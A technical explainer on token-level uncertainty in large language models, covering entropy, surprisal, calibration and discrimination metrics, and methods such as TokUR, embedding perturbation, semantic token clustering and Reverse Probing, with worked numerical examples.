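# Token-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models and Why Whole-Answer Measures Miss It

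## What does a language model's uncertainty about the next token mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has more than a hundred thousand entries. At each step the network computes a probability for every entry. Software then picks one token using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the step repeats.

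Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to use these probabilities, and other traces of the model's computation, to tell when an answer may be wrong. With a reliable warning, a system could decline to answer, ask the user for a missing detail or reason for longer, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes. Many methods assign a single number to the whole response. Token-level uncertainty concerns how open the choice was at each step and whether another choice would have led to another answer.

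### From text to probabilities

The text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written, enters the network as a list of vectors, one per token. Successive layers transform these vectors. At the last position the network converts the final vector into one number for each vocabulary entry, called a logit. Logits can be negative or large, so a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

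p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T)

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a text has reached "The meeting is on", and only three tokens have any real chance: "Monday" with probability 0.5, "Tuesday" with 0.25 and "Friday" with 0.25. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "Monday". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different texts on different runs. A temperature T below 1 increases the differences between the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 reduces them. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and at T = 2 they become 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add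 up to at least p and draws only from those.

Each probability is conditional on everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is a product. For a response y of n tokens to a prompt x,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a 10-token response has probability 0.60 and a 200-token response has about 0.000035, even though the model was no less certain of any token in the longer one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives 0.95 for both responses.

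### Surprisal and token entropy

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. "Monday", with a probability of 1/2, has a surprisal of 1 bit, and "Tuesday" and "Friday", with a probability of 1/4 each, have 2 bits each. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the surprisal of a response is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

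Token entropy is the average surprisal over the whole next-token distribution, each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

For the meeting example, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The lowest possible entropy is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the highest for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, here 2.8.

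Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before a token is sampled, while surprisal measures how improbable the sampled token was. The two can differ greatly. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.16 bits, but sampling one of the unlikely tokens gives a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Entropy also depends on the decoding settings. Logits that give 1.5 bits at temperature 1 can give 1.25 bits at temperature 0.5, so an entropy figure means little unless the reader knows whether it was calculated before or after applying temperature and top-p.

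High entropy is often reasonable. People disagree when they guess the next word, and *Predict the Next Word* (2024) uses the spread of their guesses as the standard for a model's distribution. If nothing in the text determines the day of the meeting, an entropy of 1.5 bits is fair. But a model that never learned which of three years a treaty took effect in might also have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The literature calls the uncertainty about the meeting aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge of the same sort would not remove it, and the uncertainty about the treaty epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that predictive entropy is high in both cases and cannot, by itself, distinguish them.

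### What training does to the probabilities

Low entropy is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the model learned its probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to lower its average surprisal at the actual next token. This produces a base model. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) classifies pretraining as distribution estimation, in which an ideal base model would give each continuation the probability with which it occurs in text.

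A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

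Lambert divides the later training into three kinds. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good responses to teach the model to answer requests. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards responses that people like better, usually using a second model trained to predict those preferences. The newest kind is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each result (for example, by comparing a number or running code against tests), and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) uses the term "judge" for both the learned preference model and the checking program.

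Most current reasoning models were trained with checkable rewards. The forerunner of these models was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model writes these steps without being asked, often at great length, and the text before its final answer is called its reasoning trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that one part of the reward was for a correct answer and another was for enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags. The model's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for the next version, the company started by training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a further supervised stage, and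 finally used more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless.

Instruction and preference tuning concentrate a model's next-token probability on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama models before and after such tuning and converted average entropy into an effective number of plausible next tokens. This number was two to five times lower in the tuned models. At the start of a response, tuning could reduce it from 12 to 1.2.

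A good part of that tenfold drop reflects less uncertainty about how to begin a reply, rather than more knowledge. When Yang and colleagues gave a base model the first few words of a typical assistant's reply, its number of plausible continuations fell in much the same way. The number also tends to fall as a response gets longer, so a long reasoning trace puts the answer in the most predictable part of the text. Having fewer plausible continuations makes tuned models less sensitive to sampling settings. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), changes in temperature and top-p typically moved their benchmark results by less than 10%, against up to 31% for base models.

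### Three things "how sure is the model?" can mean

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that distinguishes the possible meanings. A user asks who the current British head of state is, and the model starts working out the date by writing "The current year is". One likely continuation is "2021", which leads to Queen Elizabeth, and another is "2024", which leads to King Charles.

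In an invented example, a model gives "2024" a probability of 0.6 and "2021" a probability of 0.4. After "2024", it names Charles with probability 0.98 and Elizabeth with probability 0.02. After "2021", these two probabilities are swapped.

The model is not very sure which year to write. The entropy of its next-word prediction there is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. It is much surer of the name, where the entropy is 0.14 bits whichever year came before.

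The outcome distribution at a given point in the text is the set of probabilities of the possible final answers from there. Before the year appears, the chance of ending on Charles is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. Once the model writes "2021", that chance drops to 0.02, so a single token changes which answer is most likely. Someone who looked only at the name would find 98% certainty on either path and no sign that the answer had been uncertain before the year appeared. Bigelow and colleagues see this weakness in methods that read the last few tokens, which the preceding text largely determines.

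Whether the answer is true depends on facts outside the model. Elizabeth II died in September 2022, so a response that includes "2021" ends in a false statement, even though the model gives the decisive word a probability of 0.98. In 2026 neither year is current, but one of them still leads to the right monarch.

None of the three quantities determines the others. A model may split its probability between "King Charles", "Charles III" and "The head of state is" when each would begin an answer naming the same man. This is uncertainty about wording, and it is one reason researchers devised semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. A model's answers can also agree and be wrong, as when Liang and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, kept giving the same incorrect answer to a mathematics question. They therefore reserve "uncertainty" for the spread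 of the model's predictions and "confidence" for a claim about being correct, and only the latter can be checked against a reference answer.

Wagner and Abend take the distinction further. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that reproduces honest reports of tosses should write "heads" with probability 0.7. A model rewarded for correctly predicting the next toss should write "heads" every time, because any other policy scores worse. Its probability for the word then approaches 1 while the chance of heads stays at 0.7. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning push models towards the second behaviour because they reward individual responses rather than distributions (though developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the earlier model). On this view, the familiar finding that tuned models are overconfident is "a category error", because their token probabilities were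 never estimates of being right. Wagner and Abend would have the model write its probability in its response.

The evidence fits this argument reasonably well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, summarising earlier work, report that the probabilities of base models match their accuracy fairly closely on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction and preference tuning worsen the match even where accuracy improves. The argument explains why 0.98 need not mean "right 98 times in 100", but it does not show that 0.98 and 0.93 carry the same information. If a model tended to give 0.98 to its correct answers and 0.93 to its mistakes, the figures would be poor estimates of its accuracy but very useful for detecting mistakes. How well probabilities match accuracy and how well they separate correct answers from mistakes therefore need separate measurements.

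### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if a fraction p of the answers given confidence p are right. For example, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 should be right. Calibration describes a whole set of answers. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify its mistakes. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values.

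The table shows three ways of scoring six hypothetical answers, four of which are correct. The inflated score compresses the graded scores into the range above 0.9 but keeps their order. The constant score gives every answer the overall accuracy, two in three.

| | Right? | Graded score | Inflated score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
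| Answer 3 | no | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Answer 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Answer 5 | yes | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Answer 6 | no | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error, two bins (lower is better) | | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| PR-AUC for right answers (higher is better) | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
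| PR-AUC for errors (higher is better) | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose we sort the answers into two bins, one for scores below 0.5 and one for scores above. Under the graded score, the four answers in the upper bin average 0.75 and three are right, so the gap between average score and accuracy is zero. The two answers in the lower bin average 0.3 and one is right, so the gap is 0.2. Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin gives an error of 0.07. The six inflated scores all fall in the upper bin, where they average 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.67, so the error is 0.29.

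The table shows two well-known defects of ECE. First, the constant score gets a perfect 0.00 even though it gives the user no information about any particular answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this trick. Second, the result depends on the bins. Using three equal bins instead of two would raise the graded score's error from 0.07 to 0.27, almost as bad as the inflated score's. Having only six answers exaggerates this effect, but larger samples do not eliminate it.

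The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For answer 1 under the graded score, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and for answer 3 it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected result. The constant score therefore cannot reach a Brier score of zero. The Brier score also mixes calibration with sharpness, which is how far confidences move from the average towards 0 and 1. For this reason, *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, does not treat it as a pure measure of calibration and reports ECE and AUROC beside it.

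AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose that, of six answers, only answers 3 and 6 are wrong. Pairing each of the four right answers with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Answers 1 and 2 score higher than both wrong answers, and answers 4 and 5 score higher than only answer 6, so six of the eight pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

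PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of answers so far that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers found so far. To calculate PR-AUC, we move down the ranking, note the precision at each right answer, and average these values. Here they are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.89. *ChainUQ* (2026) recommends PR-AUC for sets in which right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse. But it needs careful reading because its value depends on whether the targets are right answers or errors. If they are errors, we start at the bottom of the same ranking and get 0.75. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the two versions separately. A useless score has a PR-AUC equal to the share of targets in the set, which is 0.67 for right answers and 0.33 for errors, while its AUROC is always 0.5.

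The inflated score ranks the answers exactly as well as the graded one but is far worse calibrated. Its Brier score is worse than that of the constant, which cannot rank answers at all. This kind of miscalibration can often be corrected by using answers already marked right or wrong to fit a rule that lowers the inflated values without changing their order. Such a rule cannot improve a poor ranking, and Gillis and Trappenberg caution that these corrections work less well when the questions change in kind.

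Ranking is also a more natural test than calibration for token-level signals. An entropy of 1.5 bits is not a probability, so expected calibration error (ECE) does not apply to it directly. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) rescales the uncertainty scores so that the least uncertain answer in the test set has confidence 1 and the most uncertain has confidence 0. This does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but it makes ECE depend heavily on those two answers.

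## How is uncertainty measured at a single generation step?

The measures that need the least extra computation use only the next-token distribution, which the model already produces. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens (the margin), and the number of tokens, counted from the most likely, needed to reach 90% of the probability. It also uses surprisal, but computes it for the most likely token, whether or not the model generated that token. Under greedy decoding, this equals the surprisal of the generated token because the model always picks the most likely one.

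### Where the signals disagree

In one invented distribution, a two-way tie, two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. In another, a long tail, one token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each.

| | Two-way tie | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 bit | 2.35 bits |
| Tokens needed to reach 90% | 2 | 21 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal of the most probable token | 1.00 bit | 0.51 bits |

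The long tail is more uncertain than the tie by entropy and number of tokens, but less uncertain by margin and surprisal. Entropy is the better guide to how varied the continuations could be, while the margin shows how close the two most likely tokens are in probability. In the long tail, the thirty unlikely tokens contribute 1.99 of the 2.35 bits of entropy, although each has only a 1% chance of being sampled. The four values in the table are fixed, but the surprisal of a sampled token would vary from run to run.

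### One distribution, three causes

An even split between two tokens can come from a choice of wording ("King" or "Charles" for the same monarch), an open question (the day of the meeting) or missing knowledge (the year of the treaty). The four signals can't distinguish these causes because each one produces the same values, those shown for the two-way tie.

Every signal in the table depends only on the probabilities, not on the words they belong to. No formula of this kind can therefore distinguish a choice of wording from an open question or from ignorance.

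In real reasoning traces, the least probable token is not always where the error is. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, show a solution in which a Llama model factorised 216,000 as 2⁴ × 3³ × 5³. The first factor should be 2⁶, but the least probable token in the passage was a harmless "we" at the start of a sentence. They also often found low probabilities for the dollar sign that opens a formula, even when nothing was wrong there.

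Separating the causes of uncertainty requires information from outside the next-token distribution. Researchers have tried changing the model's weights, perturbing its input, comparing the meanings of tokens, and learning from human labels.

### Altering the weights: TokUR

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea from Bayesian statistics to each token. The idea is to compare the predictions of several models that all fit the training data about equally well. If each model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Tuesday, the text probably leaves the day open. If each model is confident about the year of a treaty but they give different years, the training data didn't determine the answer, and more data might.

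Let p₁, …, p_M be the next-token distributions of M models, and let p̄ be their average. The method defines three quantities:

Total uncertainty = H(p̄)

Aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

Epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Here H is the entropy. To see what the difference measures, note that p̄ is the average of the individual distributions, so the total equals the average over models of −Σ p_m(w) log₂ p̄(w). Subtracting the aleatoric part leaves

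Epistemic uncertainty = average over models of Σ p_m(w) log₂ [p_m(w) / p̄(w)]

Each sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one model from the average, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Epistemic uncertainty therefore measures how much the models disagree.

The table applies the formulas to two models choosing between two tokens.

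| | Both models undecided | Each sure of a different token |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Average distribution | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0.53 bits |

The average distribution is the same in both columns, so its entropy is also the same. The split distinguishes the two cases, but it has limits. Two models that both hesitate between "King" and "Charles" have high aleatoric uncertainty, so the method does not distinguish a choice of wording from an open question. If neither model knows the answer and each gives both years a probability of 0.5, their shared ignorance is also counted as aleatoric uncertainty.

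Training many large models would cost far too much, so Zhang and colleagues make slightly altered copies of one. They change the query and key matrices in every attention layer, which control how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. For each matrix W₀ they find its eight strongest output directions by singular value decomposition and collect them as the columns of a matrix U′. They then draw a matrix ε of random Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 0.1 and set

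W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The noise is called "low-rank" because it acts along only eight directions, so it takes little compute. The unaltered model chooses every token, while two noisy samples of the weights give the distributions p₁ and p₂ for the same step. The score for a response is the sum of its token scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these sums ranked correct solutions to maths problems above incorrect ones. On MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 26%. Total uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.72 for DeepConf, the best competing method. DeepConf averages the log probabilities of the leading candidates at each step. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the epistemic part reached 0.83 and the best competitor 0.76. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, DeepConf was slightly ahead with both models.

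Most of the lead on harder problems comes from adding up token scores rather than averaging them, as the competing methods do. The comparison shown here is from the paper's appendix and covers the 1-billion-parameter model. DeepScaleR is a set of harder problems from mixed sources.

| AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
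| Log probability, summed | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| TokUR total, summed | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| TokUR epistemic, summed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Log probability, averaged | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Entropy, averaged | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| TokUR total, averaged | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| TokUR epistemic, averaged | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Summing log probabilities, which doesn't require altering the model's weights, comes within two points of TokUR on every set. Token count alone comes close on the two harder sets, since wrong solutions there tend to be longer. When scores are averaged over length, total uncertainty does no better than ordinary entropy. The epistemic part adds about five points on the harder sets but loses about as many on GSM8K.

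The epistemic score did better in another of their experiments. They sampled 16 solutions per MATH500 problem, kept the top-scoring tenth and took the most common answer, this time dividing every TokUR score by length. Accuracy for the small Llama was 28.3% with epistemic uncertainty, 27.1% with total uncertainty and 26.4% with average log probability. The standard deviation over ten repeats was around one point, so the gain is modest. For the larger Llama, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 51.3% and 50.9%.

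The epistemic score may only partly measure the model's ignorance. In a full Bayesian treatment, the training data would determine which alternative models are plausible, but in TokUR the researchers choose the size of the noise. The measured uncertainty rises steeply once the noise's standard deviation passes about 0.2. Altered copies of one model also probably share most of its gaps in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary considerably between draws and that repeated sampling is a burden for real-time use.

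### Disturbing the input

Wen and colleagues add noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the network, rather than changing the weights. Once the model has written a response, they add a little Gaussian noise to every embedding in the prompt and the response, run the network again and record the log probability of each response token. A single run covers every token in the response because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. They do 20 of these runs, and a token's uncertainty score is the variance of its log probability across them.

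The adversarial version replaces the random noise with a tiny shift of the embeddings in the direction that would most reduce the log probability of the whole response. A token's score is the amount by which its own log probability falls. This takes one backward pass through the network to find the direction, and one forward pass.

Sensitivity can reveal uncertainty because the probabilities must sum to 1, so a disturbance that lowers the chosen token's probability must raise that of at least one other token. Wen and colleagues call such a token a rival. Let δ be the gradient of the chosen token's log probability with respect to the embeddings. A longer δ means greater sensitivity, and for small random noise with variance σ², the score is approximately σ²‖δ‖². The rival's gradient δ* points partly against δ.

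Let g be the chosen token's log probability minus the rival's. If g changes roughly in a straight line nearby, the distance from the present embeddings to the point where the two tokens tie is about

|g| / ‖δ − δ*‖

Because the two gradients point against each other, the denominator is at least ‖δ‖. If |g| stays below a constant C, the distance is at most C / ‖δ‖, so high sensitivity implies that a tie is close. In one logic puzzle, a model wrote that a character was "telling" the truth when it should have written "lying". "Lying" and "actually" were joint runners-up, so the margin would have treated them alike, but only "lying" gained sharply when the embeddings shifted.

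The argument does not work in reverse, so low sensitivity does not show that a tie is far away. Even when a tie is close, both options can be good ways to continue.

To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected 300 wrong responses to competition maths problems (MATH) and 500 to logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5.2 marked the first wrong step in each response and agreed with human judgement about 91% of the time. A score succeeded if at least one of its three highest-scoring tokens fell inside that step. The table gives success rates for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

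| | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Margin | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| TokUR | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Random noise in embeddings | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
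| Adversarial shift of embeddings | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.06 for maths and ±0.04 for logic. The adversarial shift scores higher than entropy by more than these margins in every column. This test is also fairer to TokUR than the one on whole solutions, because ranking tokens within one response removes the advantage of counting them. On logic, TokUR clearly beats entropy with Qwen and Mistral but barely differs from it with Llama.

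Even the best score misses the first wrong step about half the time or more. The model sometimes makes its mistake with full confidence. Qwen also produced a high score for the word "what" after "let's summarize", where several continuations were possible and none was wrong. Wen and colleagues saw similar surges in correct solutions. When they scored whole responses, their method did worse than comparing several sampled answers. The test therefore shows where to look in a response already known to be wrong, but it doesn't measure how well step signals can predict that a response is wrong.

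This method has even more trouble with factual errors. On FactScore, which checks individual statements in generated biographies, random noise gave AUROCs of 0.67 for Llama, 0.59 for Qwen and 0.56 for Mistral. Plain entropy gave 0.63, 0.63 and 0.67. A method that checks whether each statement recurs across several generated biographies reached 0.74, 0.88 and 0.87. Wen and colleagues suggest that false associations can be too stable for slight noise to disrupt. In one biography, a model correctly called Billy Snedden an Australian politician but then wrongly gave his birthplace as Melbourne, probably because Australian politicians are often associated with that city.

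The overhead is small. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on one GH200 processor, 20 noisy runs added about 0.90 seconds per response. The adversarial version added 0.28 seconds and about 3 gigabytes of memory.

### Pooling tokens with like meaning

Semantic Token Clustering reduces the effect of word choice by adding the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings. If a model gives "TV" a probability of 0.5 and "television" 0.45, the surprisal of "TV" is 1 bit, even though there is little uncertainty about the meaning. The combined probability is 0.95, which lowers the surprisal to 0.07 bits.

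*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters in advance, using the model's input and output vectors for each token. One cluster contains "TV", "television" and their variants with capitals and spaces. The method leaves out function words such as "the". It also leaves out numerals, because two numbers can have similar vectors without being equal.

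When the model writes a token, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are in the same cluster or match the beginning of the text that follows. If the model writes "television", both "tele" and "televis" count because either could start the word. The uncertainty of an answer is 1 minus the product of these sums.

Cao and colleagues tested the score on six open models and three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA (9,960 questions), Natural Questions (3,610) and WebQuestions (2,032). GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct. With Llama-3-8B, pooling raised the AUROC of the plain answer probability from 0.86 to 0.88 on TriviaQA, from 0.74 to 0.78 on Natural Questions and from 0.72 to 0.74 on WebQuestions. Semantic entropy, which needed five extra sampled answers and a separate model to compare their meanings, had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, in the same order.

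Against 14 competing methods, pooling ranked first in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, though often by less than 0.01. The closest competitor was usually Claim Conditioned Probability, which uses a separate language model to judge which alternative tokens would change the meaning. The main difference is running time. For all of Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, pooling added about 6 seconds, Claim Conditioned Probability 375 seconds and semantic entropy 1,071 seconds. Building the clusters for pooling took another 18 minutes, but this is done only once per model.

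The improvement over plain probability, between 0.01 and 0.06 across the 18 combinations, roughly indicates how much wording distorts the scores of short answers. It is less informative about long reasoning traces, where the product of probabilities shrinks with every token. The clusters also ignore context, so "buy", "bought" and "purchased" are always grouped together, and a word with two senses belongs to only one cluster. Pooling cannot distinguish the open meeting day from the forgotten treaty date, because the competing tokens differ in meaning in both cases.

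### Learning from labelled clinical text

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) does not try to define types of uncertainty, but trains a classifier to recognise tokens that medical experts have marked as unsupported. The tokens come from summaries written for patients leaving hospital, each based on a longer record of the hospital stay.

The researchers run the finished summary through a language model twice, once with the record before it and once without. At each position, they compare the two probabilities of the token that appears there. Suppose the record mentions artificial tears and raises the probability of "tears" from 0.05 to 0.8. The log probability rises by 4 bits, which suggests that the record supports the word. If the name of a heart drug has a probability of 0.05 both times, the record did not make it more likely.

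This comparison is one of up to 454 features per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for models with 70 billion. Others include entropy, the margin, the probabilities of neighbouring tokens, attention to the record and whether the token is a medical term. The most consistently useful feature was the change in free energy, which is computed from the raw logits as −log Σ exp(z(v)). Adding the same number to every logit changes the free energy but not the probabilities, so this feature contains information that softmax discards.

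The data consist of 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 generated by a language model. Experts marked 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries as unsupported and 2.1% in the generated ones. Because unsupported tokens are so rare, Xiao and colleagues rely on PR-AUC, where chance performance is about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones. Their best result on the doctors' summaries was 0.60, using Mistral-7B, while the best of eight adapted methods reached 0.09 with the same model. On the generated summaries, the corresponding scores were 0.31 and 0.21. In a test with BioMistral-7B, token entropy scored 0.07 on the doctors' summaries, no better than chance.

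Reverse Probing did not do better with larger models. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it scored 0.39 on the doctors' summaries and only narrowly beat the best competitor on the generated ones, 0.19 to 0.18. Xiao and colleagues suspect that larger models are more uniformly confident, or that sampling a limited number of layers misses more of what happens inside them. Reverse Probing took under 20 minutes to score 100 summaries on one B200 processor, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that generate repeated samples.

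Reverse Probing had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from the experts' labels and the eight competitors did not. There is little evidence that what it learned is general, since the generated summaries contain only about 114 marked passages and both sets come from one hospital's records. Its target also differs from the probed model's own uncertainty, because that model did not write the summaries and a statement missing from the record may still be true. Reverse Probing uses a language model to check a text against its source, which is valuable in a hospital but leaves open whether the same features would reveal a model's uncertainty about its own reasoning.

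### What a commercial interface reveals

All four methods require an open model. TokUR alters weights, Wen and colleagues alter embeddings, Cao and colleagues need token vectors and the full distribution, and Reverse Probing uses hidden layers. Providers of closed models reveal much less. In tests published in June 2026, Thoria and colleagues could obtain only the 20 highest log probabilities at each step from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Anthropic's Claude models. For open models they collected the top 200, which covered around 99% of the probability. The closed-model limits may not apply to current interfaces, because newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a provider can change what it returns with any release.

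The effect of a 20-token limit depends on the distribution. It does not distort the measurements for the two-way tie. In the long tail, the 20 visible tokens have a combined probability of 0.89, so they show only that reaching 90% takes more than 20 tokens. Rescaling the visible probabilities to sum to 1 would give a count of 12 instead of the true 21. The entropy of the visible part is 1.62 bits, or 1.65 after rescaling, compared with 2.35 bits for the full distribution.

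The margin and the surprisal of the most probable token can still be computed after truncation, because the margin needs only the two highest probabilities and the surprisal needs only the highest. Thoria and colleagues list surprisal among the signals that truncation makes unreliable, but their formula uses only the top token's probability. The surprisal of a sampled token can be computed whenever the interface reports that token's probability.

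Part of the lost entropy is recoverable. No hidden token can be more probable than the twentieth token, which here has a probability of 0.01, so each hidden token has a surprisal of at least 6.64 bits. The hidden tokens have a combined probability of 0.11, so they contribute at least 0.11 × 6.64 = 0.73 bits. Adding this to the 1.62 bits from the visible tokens gives a lower limit of 2.35 bits for the full entropy. In this example, the limit equals the exact value because each hidden token also has a probability of 0.01.

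Without log probabilities, a user can only estimate a step's distribution by sampling the next token many times from the same point, if the interface allows a response to start from a fixed text. With a hundred samples, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and a token with a probability of 0.01 will not appear at all about a third of the time.

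## How can one token change the final answer, and how is its effect measured?

The next-token distribution shows how likely each token was, but not which final answers would follow from it. To find out, researchers stop a response at some point, sample many continuations from there, called rollouts, and count how often each answer appears.

The texts a model could write after a prompt form a tree, in which each token is a branch and each complete response is a path from the root to a tip. Many paths end in the same answer, since a model can word one solution in many ways. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that a few tokens are "forking tokens", where choosing another probable token would probably have led to a different answer. They consider only probable alternatives because forcing a word like "coconut" into a story would change almost any plot, but the model would hardly ever write it.

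### The outcome distribution

Let o(a) be the probability that the outcome distribution gives to answer a just before a given step, and let o(a | w) be the probability of a once the model has written token w there. The first is an average of the second over the possible tokens:

o(a) = Σ p(w) × o(a | w)

In the head-of-state example, "King Charles" had a probability of 0.596 before the model wrote the year. The token "2024", which has probability 0.6, raises this by 0.384, and "2021", which has probability 0.4, lowers it by 0.576. The average change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.384 − 0.4 × 0.576 = 0. At every step of every response, the next token can change the outcome distribution a lot, but this weighted average is always zero.

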